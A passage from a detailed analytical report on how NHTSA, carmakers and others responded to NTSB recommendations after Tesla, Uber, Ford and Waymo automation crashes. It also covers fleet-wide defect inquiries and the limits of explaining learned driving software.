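| Driver monitoring | H-17-42, six carmakers | Sense the driver's engagement more effectively | Five replied | Open–Acceptable Response for five, Unacceptable for one, March 2026 |
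| | H-20-3 and H-20-4, NHTSA | Develop a performance standard, then make it binding | Research, but no standard | Closed–Acceptable Action/Superseded, March 2026 |
| | H-20-7, SAE International | Help NHTSA develop the standard | None | Closed–Unacceptable Action/No Response Received, March 2026 |
| Testing on public roads | H-19-47 and H-19-48, NHTSA | Require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate them | Declined in 2020 | Open–Unacceptable Response, February 2021 |
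| | H-19-49 and H-19-50, Arizona | Require applications to test, and have experts review them | None by February 2021 | Open–Await Response, February 2021 |
| | H-19-51, association of state vehicle regulators | Urge all states to do the same | Did so | Closed–Acceptable Action, December 2020 |
| | H-19-52, Uber | Finish its safety management system | Began, then sold the unit | Closed, April 2024 |

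The other four, all from the Mountain View investigation, concerned drivers' phone use. In H-20-5 and H-20-6, the board asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, to press employers to ban phone use while driving and to penalise those that ignored the hazard. In H-20-8, it asked Apple, Google, Samsung and other manufacturers to add a lock, on by default, that would disable distracting functions in a moving vehicle. In H-20-9, it asked Apple, Walter Huang's employer, to ban non-emergency phone use by staff who were driving for work or using company devices.

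iPhones have had a driving mode since 2017, but it is optional, and an optional mode does little for someone who wants to play a game. A compulsory lock has its own difficulty, because a phone cannot easily tell a driver from a passenger.

### Five carmakers replied and Tesla did not

The NTSB issued H-17-41 and H-17-42 to six carmakers: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. All six sold Level 2 systems that monitored the driver's attention only by torque on the steering wheel.

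Claims Journal reported that by February 2020, Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had told the board how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board had accepted their answers. Tesla had sent nothing to the staff who track recommendations, almost two and a half years after the board's request. "It's not the norm," said Chris O'Neil, a board spokesman, who added that most recipients reply within the allotted 90 days.

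The board could give an acceptable rating to a carmaker that had explained its system but not improved it much. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards poor on several systems, including ones from BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo.

Tesla gave the board its view of H-17-41, though not in a formal reply. It said that limits on where a system works "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. The NTSB pointed out that this contradicts the SAE definitions, under which a Level 2 system has a limited operational design domain (ODD). Tesla's position is also hard to reconcile with the limits in its own manual, which the company left drivers to enforce.

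In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, wrote to Elon Musk. Tesla had begun to let owners request "Full Self-Driving Beta", trial software that extended its automation to city streets. She objected that Tesla was doing this before addressing "the very design shortcomings" that had contributed to earlier fatal crashes, Insurance Journal reported. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, she noted that the other five carmakers had described what they would do about the board's recommendations, but Tesla had never officially responded. She invited Musk to carry out the recommendations if he was serious about safety, but she could not require him to do so.

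Tesla's actions were somewhat better than its correspondence with the board. In May 2021, five months before Homendy wrote, Tesla began using the camera inside its cars to monitor drivers, which is roughly what H-17-42 called for. The NTSB was evidently not satisfied. In March 2026 it still listed the response of one of the six carmakers as unacceptable. It did not name the carmaker, but in 2021 the one with that rating was Tesla.

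### Why NHTSA would not verify the limits

NHTSA could have put pressure on carmakers that would not restrict their systems voluntarily, and in recommendation H-17-38 the board asked it to develop a way to check for such restrictions. In February 2018 the agency replied that it had "no current plans" to do so (NHTSA, 2018). It said it would act if it found a safety-related defect trend or learned of incidents in which a system had not performed as designed. The second condition would have excluded the Williston crash, where the system had performed as designed.

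NHTSA (2020) gave fuller reasons in June, after the board had repeated the request in its Mountain View report. It said that the conditions a system is designed for involve many factors, including speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, and that carmakers' systems differ greatly and can change overnight through a software update. Federal safety standards must by law be objective and practicable, and NHTSA thought that writing one to cover every system on the market would be extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible. It added that a system restricted to mapped highways will not switch on at a test track, so engineers cannot safely test its other limits there.

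These are serious objections to a single standard for every condition, but weaker ones to what the board had asked for, a method of verifying that safeguards existed. An inspector could check the safeguard for road type by driving a car onto an unsuitable road and trying to switch the system on. Such a check on State Road 24, the undivided road that Joshua Brown used before his crash, would have shown that Autosteer did not enforce the limit in Tesla's manual. It would not have covered weather or lighting, but the Williston and Delray Beach crashes did not depend on either.

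NHTSA went further on automatic braking, issuing a binding standard in May 2024 that will apply to most new light vehicles from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least start braking at up to 90 mph. They will also have to avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. But the tests for vehicles are based on three types of rear-end crash, so the standard does not require a car to brake for a crossing trailer or a crash attenuator, the kinds of obstacle the board had listed in H-20-1.

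### Crash data and the Standing General Order

NHTSA began work on the data recommendations three days after the board adopted the Williston report, when it wrote to SAE International to ask for help in defining what cars should record. The agency preferred voluntary compliance until the industry agreed on standard data. By June 2020 an SAE task force had adopted a standard for data loggers, but only for cars with an automated driving system (ADS), a category that excludes Autopilot and every other Level 2 system.

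Federal plans for autumn 2024 included a first step towards adding data on partial automation to the rules for event data recorders (EDRs), but NHTSA cancelled it in 2025. By then, the European Union required all new passenger cars to have recorders that capture the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB called the American inaction "alarming", classified the responses to recommendations H-17-37 and H-17-39 as unacceptable, closed both and issued a replacement. According to the summary of its March 2026 meeting, the NTSB classified NHTSA's response to the replacement as unacceptable on the same day it issued the replacement.

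NHTSA did much more about H-17-40, the request for crash reports. In mid-2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving automation. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information from companies, so it avoided the long process of writing a new safety standard.

When the two Fords crashed in 2024, a company had to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these applied:

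- Someone died.
- Someone went to hospital.
- The crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.
- An airbag deployed.
- A tow truck removed a vehicle.

The company had one day after learning of a crash in any of the first three categories to report it, and five days for the others. NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect that May. On 16 June 2025, the third amendment gave companies five days for every type of report. The order was still in force in 2026, when NHTSA applied in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* to extend the order's reporting requirements.

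The longer deadline probably matters less than when the clock starts, because a company can't report a crash it doesn't know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the board's investigators called.

This effect may be large. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 Level 2 reports, about 85 percent of all such reports. The next highest carmaker submitted 99, and nine submitted fewer than ten each. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers other than Tesla had lane centring, and so could probably steer and control speed together. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, and these data were the source of 83 percent of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not even transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Differences in how often drivers use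 the systems, and how well the systems perform, may explain some of the gap. But ranking carmakers by these totals would partly penalise Tesla for being the best at finding out about its own crashes.

The order also omits the last item in H-17-40, the miles that people drive with automation on. Without that mileage, nobody can turn the reports into a crash rate.

The board accepted that the order met much of its request but still closed H-17-40 as unacceptable. It said that carmakers did not have to record the relevant data or make it readily available to investigators, and had no reliable way of learning about crashes. That verdict seems harsh, since the order gave the regulator thousands of reports to examine, whereas the board had investigated only four Level 2 crashes by 2020.

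### A monitoring standard that nobody wrote

In its Mountain View report, the board asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop a performance standard for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to make it binding. NHTSA replied that two SAE committees were looking at the subject and that an NHTSA representative was working with them. By July 2025, NHTSA was telling the board's investigators that SAE had shown little interest. SAE never answered the board.

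NHTSA continued its research and presented some initial results in November 2025, but had not proposed a standard when the board returned to the subject in March 2026. The board nevertheless closed its two recommendations to NHTSA as "acceptable" because of this research, and replaced them with a more specific one. Six years after Mountain View, American carmakers could still choose whether and how to monitor drivers. The European Union has required distraction-detection systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

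The labels can therefore mislead readers about how much safer the roads became. NHTSA earned an "acceptable" closure without writing a standard for driver monitoring, but an "unacceptable" one despite creating a national system of crash reports. The board judged each response by how well it matched the recommendation and how willing the recipient seemed.

### Who checks a test on a public road?

After the Tempe crash, the board wanted every developer to submit a safety self-assessment to NHTSA before testing on public roads, and NHTSA to evaluate whether the plan had adequate safeguards. In its letter, NTSB (2019), the board specifically mentioned monitoring the operator.

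NHTSA (2020) declined in March, saying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information from a safety perspective and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more consensus. When the board asked in July about school buses in developers' plans, NHTSA (2020) replied that it "does not evaluate" the voluntary reports "or their adequacy". Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* reports that James Owens, the agency's acting head, had told a Senate hearing that NHTSA would set standards once the technology was proven and that it needed to move slowly to avoid stifling innovation.

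NHTSA had a point that mandatory reports are of limited use if nobody knows how to score them. But the board was asking for more basic checks, such as whether a company has a plan for an inattentive operator, which NHTSA could make without agreement on how safe the software is. Waiting for the technology to be proven also does little to protect people who share the road with it during the tests.

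The board had evidence that companies' assurances needed checking. In 2017, a driverless shuttle had a minor collision with a truck in Las Vegas. To import the shuttle, its operator, Keolis, had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be positioned to take control, but investigators found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. In its 2021 comments, the NTSB called NHTSA's description of careful analysis before road tests "probably unrealistic".

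Federal policy has not moved towards the board's position. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme to review automated vehicles. The administration that took office that month made removing regulatory barriers a main aim of its automated vehicle policy. The NTSB's overview still lists the lack of any federal requirement to manage risk in road tests as a safety problem.

Arizona had not answered the board by February 2021, 14 months after the board asked it to require developers to submit applications for expert review. That year its legislature put much of Governor Doug Ducey's 2018 order on driverless cars into law, and companies running such cars had to provide a plan for dealing with the police. The law did not create the review process, so a developer with a safety operator in the car still did not need approval for its plan to keep that person attentive.

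The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) carried out the board's recommendation within a year. The board had asked it only to tell states about the crash and encourage them to review applications, which required no new law or car redesign and left states free to ignore the advice.

Uber made progress on its safety management system, and the board rated the company's response to its recommendation acceptable. But in January 2021 Uber sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora. The board closed the recommendation in April 2024, more than three years after Uber had stopped testing self-driving cars itself. The closure did not establish whether Aurora had kept the new safety procedures. The board had addressed the recommendation only to Uber, so it did not automatically bind, or even formally reach, Aurora when that company took over the engineers and software.

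### The investigation that led to a recall

NHTSA's defect investigations did more to change Autopilot than any response to the board's recommendations. Yet at first NHTSA also rejected H-20-2, the board's request for such an investigation. The board thought NHTSA's first inquiry, which closed in 2017, had not thoroughly examined how drivers misused Autopilot, what would happen if they kept using it on unsuitable roads, or whether the driver monitoring worked. The board also quoted NHTSA's 2016 guidance, under which a system that fails to allow for a foreseeably distracted driver "may be an unreasonable risk to safety".

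In June 2020 NHTSA replied that it had not found a defect investigation warranted, and asked the board to close the recommendation. Fourteen months later it opened a defect investigation, prompted by 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* reported that Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

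In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the stage at which it gathers the technical evidence it would need to seek a recall. The analysis initially covered about 830,000 cars. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, and set aside 489 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

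| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

Fourteen people died in the first group. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it had been visible for ten or more. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver monitoring with few restrictions on where Autopilot could run. The NTSB had made much the same criticism after investigating a single crash in Williston.

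Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

Tesla's recall added warnings but did not block Autosteer on unsuitable roads, so a driver on a road like the one at Williston could still use it. The recall therefore brought the cars closer to meeting H-17-42, on driver monitoring, than H-17-41, on limiting the system to the conditions it was designed for.

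NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. It knew of 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Even a good remedy would not prevent every crash, so 20 crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed. The opt-in is a clearer weakness, because the drivers who most need a restriction may be the least likely to choose it.

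The NTSB changed its classification of H-20-2 as NHTSA's conduct changed. By March 2026 it rated NHTSA's response acceptable but kept the recommendation open. That is reasonable, because the board had asked NHTSA both to look for a defect and to make sure Tesla corrected it.

### California and the word "Autopilot"

None of the 22 recommendations was about the system's name, although board member Christopher Hart had criticised it in 2017. California took up the issue under its advertising rules in July 2022, when its Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

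An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and found that the marketing was deceptive. In December the department adopted a penalty that included a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply first. On 17 February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so there would be no suspension. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February Tesla went to court to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely.

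California got Tesla to change its wording, which the board could not have compelled, because the state could threaten the company's sales in its largest American market. The new name did not change what the software allows.

### How much credit does the board deserve?

The order of events makes it plausible that the board had some influence. It asked for crash reports in 2017, and NHTSA required them in 2021. It asked for an investigation of Autopilot in early 2020, and NHTSA opened one in August 2021. NHTSA eventually reached a conclusion close to the board's about Autopilot's design.

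However, NHTSA had rejected or deflected both requests. Before it acted, a new administration took office in January 2021, and Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles, mostly in crashes the board had not investigated. To justify a recall, NHTSA also needed evidence of a pattern across the fleet, which the board's handful of cases could not provide. The board probably helped define what NHTSA should look for, but it is much harder to argue that NHTSA would have done nothing without it.

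Tesla's own changes are even harder to attribute to the recommendations. The company never said that it introduced the driver camera because of H-17-42, and it also faced criticism from safety groups, competition from carmakers that already used cameras, and lawsuits like the one that ended in the *Benavides* verdict. Uber had started to reform its test programme a year before the board told it to complete the reforms, though it did so partly on the advice of Hart, the former board member.

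The board's two most persistent requests were for driver monitoring and for recorders that capture driver-assistance data. The United States requires neither, although the board has pressed for them since 2017. Europe, a rough comparison, now requires both. The board's good arguments and detailed investigations were evidently not enough without a regulator willing to act on them.

The board can recommend a standard without working out how to test it, what it would cost or whether it would survive a challenge in court, but NHTSA has to do all three. That explains why NHTSA might reject the particular rule the board proposed, but not why it took until 2021 to start collecting the crash reports that would have shown how urgent the problem was.

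## Can case-by-case investigation keep up with a changing fleet?

The NTSB completed its Williston report in 16 months, its Tempe report in 20 and its Mountain View report in 23. All three met its usual target of 12 to 24 months, but a carmaker can change a driving system overnight with a software update. By the time the Tempe report appeared, Uber had rewritten parts of the software it described.

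### The update that came before the report

Tesla made such a change after Williston. On 23 September 2016, less than five months after Joshua Brown's death and almost a year before the board adopted its report, Tesla sent version 8 of its firmware to the whole fleet. According to the NTSB, the update changed how Autopilot treated drivers who let go of the wheel:

| | Version 7.1 | Version 8, on roads with a divider or limited access |
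|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first warning above 45 mph | 1 to 5 minutes | 2 minutes, or 3 behind another vehicle |
| Wait at lower speeds | No warning unless the car was cornering fairly hard | 10 minutes (no warning below 8 mph) |
| Penalty for repeated warnings | None | Autosteer switches off after three |

In the main text of its report, the board wrote that the lockout penalty lasted an hour or until the driver restarted the car, but in an appendix it wrote that the penalty lasted for the rest of the trip. Under either rule, Brown would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck, because his car warned him seven times, six of them with a chime. The shorter wait alone might not have saved him, since a car at 74 mph covers about 2.5 miles in two minutes.

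The board knew about version 8 but still judged Tesla's monitoring ineffective, because the car continued to measure attention by torque on the steering wheel. The report's main criticism therefore still applied when it was published, although its alert timings were out of date.

A crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018 was an early sign of how the new penalty worked. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle, and when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck, the Tesla sped up and hit the truck. Levin and Beene reported that in the 14 minutes before the crash, the car had given its driver four visual warnings and one chime, and that it had detected no hands on the wheel for the final 3 minutes 41 seconds. Autopilot was still on, so unless Tesla had changed the rule again, a visual warning alone cannot have counted towards the three needed for the penalty.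 If so, a driver who responded to each visual warning before the chime could continue much as Brown had.

Faster reports would not have prevented every later crash. In Delray Beach, Florida, another Tesla went under a crossing trailer in a fatal crash nearly 18 months after the board published its Williston recommendations. By then Tesla had not answered the board's request for road restrictions and NHTSA had declined to check for them, so the delay that mattered most in this case came after the report.

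Some fleets also change more slowly than Tesla's, so a finding about one of their cars can remain accurate for years. The two Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024 were 2022 models running BlueCruise 1.0, which was installed at the factory. The NTSB reported that it was still the newest version for those cars.

### About a dozen cases in ten years

By July 2026, the board had taken up about a dozen cases in which automation was driving or was suspected of driving, six of them involving Teslas. Over the same decade, NHTSA opened 46 special crash investigations of Teslas using driver assistance or self-driving technology, according to Condon's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal, and Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* put the total at about two dozen deaths. A special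 crash investigation is also a detailed study of one crash, like the contractor's work at Williston, but it does not produce a probable cause or recommendations.

The gap is far wider for the crashes that companies must report to NHTSA. They filed about 2,900 reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025. The board has published final reports on two crashes from that period, both involving Fords. That is fewer than one for every thousand reports the companies filed.

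These were the board's other main cases, apart from the driverless shuttle in Las Vegas:

| Case | System | Time to final report | Finding or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culver City, January 2018 | Tesla Autopilot | 19 months | The driver was inattentive and relied too heavily on Autopilot, whose design let him disengage |
| Delray Beach, March 2019 | Tesla Autopilot | About 12 months | NHTSA's failure to develop a check on where Level 2 systems run was a contributing factor |
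| Spring, Texas, April 2021 | Tesla; police suspected that nobody was driving | About 22 months | The driver was speeding and impaired by alcohol and sedating medicines |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, February and March 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | 25 months | Both drivers were distracted and relied too heavily on the system; the one in Philadelphia was also impaired and speeding |
| Austin, Texas, January 2026 | Waymo driverless cars | – | Open as of March 2026 |
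| Santa Monica, California, January 2026 | Waymo driverless car | – | Open as of March 2026 |
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | – | Open as of July 2026 |

The board has not become quicker at issuing final reports. The Ford investigation took the longest and passed the two-year mark at which the board must explain a delay to Congress. The board's findings on Tesla also changed little at first. After the Culver City crash, it repeated its criticism from the Williston crash almost word for word.

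The board does publish preliminary facts sooner than it used to. It took eleven weeks after the Mountain View crash, but only 23 days after the Spring crash and 26 after the Katy crash. It also learns of crashes earlier than it did at Williston, though not always promptly. It learned of the San Antonio crash after 19 days and the Philadelphia crash after 30.

### Correcting the first story

Releasing facts early is useful when a false account is spreading. After the crash in Spring, Texas, local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat, and news outlets worldwide repeated this. Within a month, the NTSB reported that a home security camera had filmed the owner getting into that seat. Investigators also took a similar car to the site, where cruise control would switch on but Autosteer would not. They could run this test without waiting to decode the data from the burned car.

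On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight across a junction where its street ended, crossed a lawn and hit a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The crash killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. In the first account of the crash, the driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

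The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, gave a different account based on data from the car. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that Tesla sells for city streets as well as highways, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator pedal all the way down.

Tesla had told the public much the same thing four days after the crash, as Covering Katy's *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self Driving* pointed out. The board announced its investigation a day later, so there was no repeat of the dispute over early releases through which Tesla lost its party status in the Mountain View investigation, and Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation. The board's statement gives Tesla's account more weight, but the preliminary report does not explain who decoded the data or whether anyone checked them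 independently.

The board reached this finding quickly because it was answering a narrow question. It has not yet determined a probable cause, although The Next Web wrote that it had found the driver, "not FSD", responsible. The board still has to explain why the driver pressed the pedal and whether the software was steering at the time. Transport Topics (2026) reported a claim by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, that the system was not engaged at the time of the crash. The board said that the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it, which does not rule out that the software was still steering. The board may also want to know why a car with a map and cameras allowed full acceleration on a short residential street.

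### A case without a crash

The board's investigation of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, departs further from its earlier practice. It concerns cars that illegally passed school buses while children were getting on or off. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported about two dozen such incidents in Austin, none involving a collision.

NHTSA acted first, opening an inquiry on 17 October 2025. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, listed only one incident, drawn from a media report about a car in Atlanta. On 10 December Waymo told the agency that it would recall 3,067 cars to update their software. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had by then counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

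The recall did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what happened next:

1. The car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. It sent a question to one of Waymo's remote assistants, people who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
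3. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The car had stopped, and the immediate error was a person's, but in a count of violations this would look like one more failure to recognise a bus. Better training for the assistants, a clearer video feed or a rule that the car must wait for the stop arms to fold might have prevented it, whereas an update to the driving software might not have. The board has not yet determined which of these would have helped, but investigators could identify the problem only by reconstructing a single incident.

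Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told reporters that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The incident shows that people break this law too, but testing his claim would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered.

By studying violations that hurt nobody, the board has a chance to find a hazard before it kills someone. It is also treating the incidents as a series. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the board had added an incident from 25 March to the same investigation. But the pace is similar to that of earlier investigations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so at least another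 school year could pass in Austin before it appears.

In a second Waymo case, a car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had minor injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo reported the crash to the agency on 23 January and that five days later the agency opened an inquiry covering all 3,067 of Waymo's fifth-generation cars.

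### The Cruise crash that others investigated

The board appears never to have investigated one of the most serious failures of a driverless car. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

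California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. NHTSA opened a defect investigation, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the car. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was.

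The public had this explanation by January 2024, less than four months after the crash and much sooner than any final NTSB report on an automated car. It was also a good explanation, because it identified a specific error and linked it to what the car did. But Cruise had commissioned it, and had left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. Cruise later paid penalties to both NHTSA and the Justice Department over its reporting.

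The Cruise case is therefore evidence that engineers with full access can explain a driverless car's behaviour in months, and that there is no technical reason for an investigation to take 20. But it is also evidence that when a company's honesty is in doubt, outsiders need an investigator the company did not choose. The board would have provided one, along with a public docket and recommendations to other operators whose cars might also move after a collision.

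### The regulator's view of the fleet

NHTSA can begin with a pattern of complaints instead of one crash. It had several inquiries into Tesla's newer systems under way in 2026:

- **Poor visibility.** In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving after four crashes in fog or similar conditions. By April 2026 it had raised this to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars.
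- **Traffic laws.** In October 2025 it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after 58 reports of violations such as running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.
- **Late reports.** A few months before that, it began to examine why Tesla had apparently not reported crashes promptly.
- **The Cybercab.** On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) the same day to examine how the company had certified that they met federal standards.

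The figures for the visibility and traffic-law inquiries come mainly from the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

A regulator working this way can act on much weaker evidence than a fatal crash, and its actions can cover far more cars. In the Cybercab case, it acted without waiting for a crash. It can also find patterns that no single case would reveal. For example, six of the reported crashes involved Teslas that entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. One such crash might have been a freak event or a driver's mistake, but six suggest a weakness in how the system handles traffic lights.

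Fleet-wide inquiries are quicker to start but do not always finish sooner. The December 2023 recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its second Autopilot investigation. By July 2026, the visibility inquiry had run for 21 months without leading to a recall. Software changes also complicate fleet-wide inquiries. Tesla released an update to Full Self-Driving in the same week that NHTSA opened the traffic-law inquiry, so investigators had to work out which reports still described cars on the road.

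The method also depends on companies filing complete reports, and the inquiry into Tesla's late reporting casts doubt on whether they do. Ford, which had been slow to learn of its own crashes, had filed only 35 reports on Level 2 crashes by the end of 2025, three of them about fatal crashes.

### What a close study of two Fords found

Nobody could have learned from those 35 reports why Ford's system failed to respond to stopped vehicles. By examining two crashes in detail and questioning Ford's engineers, the NTSB found several relevant design choices:

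- Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this rule, and both cars were travelling faster than 70 mph.
- Drivers could use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, though neither of these drivers had switched it off.
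- The cars had a feature that adjusted the cruising speed to the speed limit, but BlueCruise did not require it. Even with the feature on, a driver could choose to go 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in the Philadelphia work zone.
- If drivers kept their hands on the wheel, the system would run at up to 113 mph, far beyond the speeds at which its emergency braking could be expected to work.

These findings are the best argument for case-by-case work. Every car running the same software version follows the same rules, so one crash can be enough to expose a weakness in thousands of cars. With a cracked axle, investigators have to inspect other axles before they can generalise, because the crack may be peculiar to that one. But one crash cannot establish how often a software weakness causes harm, or whether removing it would cause more harm by making cars brake for bridges. To find that out,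 the board needs tests or the statistics that NHTSA collects.

The Ford crashes also showed that the board's earlier advice was not enough. Ford was not among the six carmakers that received the Williston recommendations, because it sold no Level 2 cars at the time. It later did much of what the board wanted, restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways and monitoring drivers with a camera. IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals. A regulator checking for the recommended features would have found them in both cars.

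The board responded with six new recommendations. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, including top speeds that match what the sensors can handle. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, data recording, and an automatic message to the manufacturer after a serious crash. The monitoring request was awaiting a response in March 2026. The board asked Ford to improve its driver camera, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and tighten the limits on speeding.

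Both requests to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so Ford could follow them fully without changing the 2022 models, even though some of the changes might be possible through software. The board made the requests only with its final report, 25 months after the San Antonio crash. It did not have to wait that long. It issued an early recommendation about the crash attenuator at Mountain View, and a rule that makes cruise control ignore stopped vehicles is no harder to describe than the slow repair of an attenuator.

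## How far did the investigators explain the learned software?

The NTSB could explain why two Fords failed to slow for stopped vehicles because Ford's engineers had written the rule responsible and could state it. Nobody writes such a rule for a learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Engineers choose the examples and the training method. The result is a large set of numbers that turns, say, a cluster of laser reflections into the label "bicycle". An explanation of a crash involving such a component can cover three things:

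- **The output:** what the component reported at each moment, such as a label or the position of a lane line.
- **The rules:** how the hand-written software around it turned that output into steering and braking.
- **The learned cause:** why the component gave that output for that input.

The investigators established the following about each crash:

| | Output | Rules | Learned cause |
|---|---|---|---|
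| Williston | No detection of the trailer | Camera and radar had to agree before the car braked by itself | The camera chip's dataset showed the backs of vehicles; nobody tested this on the trailer |
| Mountain View | Which lane lines Autosteer followed or lost, and roughly when | The car returned to its set speed once it detected no vehicle ahead | Probably worn lines, sunshine and the vehicle ahead |
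| Tempe | Every change of label and predicted path for 5.6 seconds | How the software discarded positions, assigned goals and limited braking | Almost nothing |

The investigators' strongest explanations are of the software's rules. Their explanations of how the learned software contributed to the crashes are mostly guesses, and the weakest is for the crash with the best data.

### Two partial answers about Tesla

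Only the explanation of the Williston crash covers the training data, and it came from the regulator, NHTSA. The agency pointed to the camera chip's dataset of vehicle rear views and added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

This describes the chip in general, not what happened on US-27A. The car had not saved an image of the trailer, so investigators could not test the chip on one. The dataset also explains only why the camera would not have recognised the trailer as a vehicle. According to the NTSB, the car could also brake for unclassified objects, and the dataset does not explain why it failed to detect the trailer as one.

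NHTSA's track tests showed that the weakness was not limited to one car, but they did not show whether the camera or the radar was responsible. The tests were at least independent, and NHTSA could run them without access to the software because anyone could buy a Model S.

The Nation Thailand reported that the board blamed the vision system's "processing software" for the Mountain View crash, but this doesn't explain why the software failed. The staff suspected worn lane markings, glare and traffic. Wagman described how the car had previously steered left at the same place. Glare and traffic vary from week to week while worn paint stays worn, so the repetition points mainly to the markings, though it doesn't show how the network processed them.

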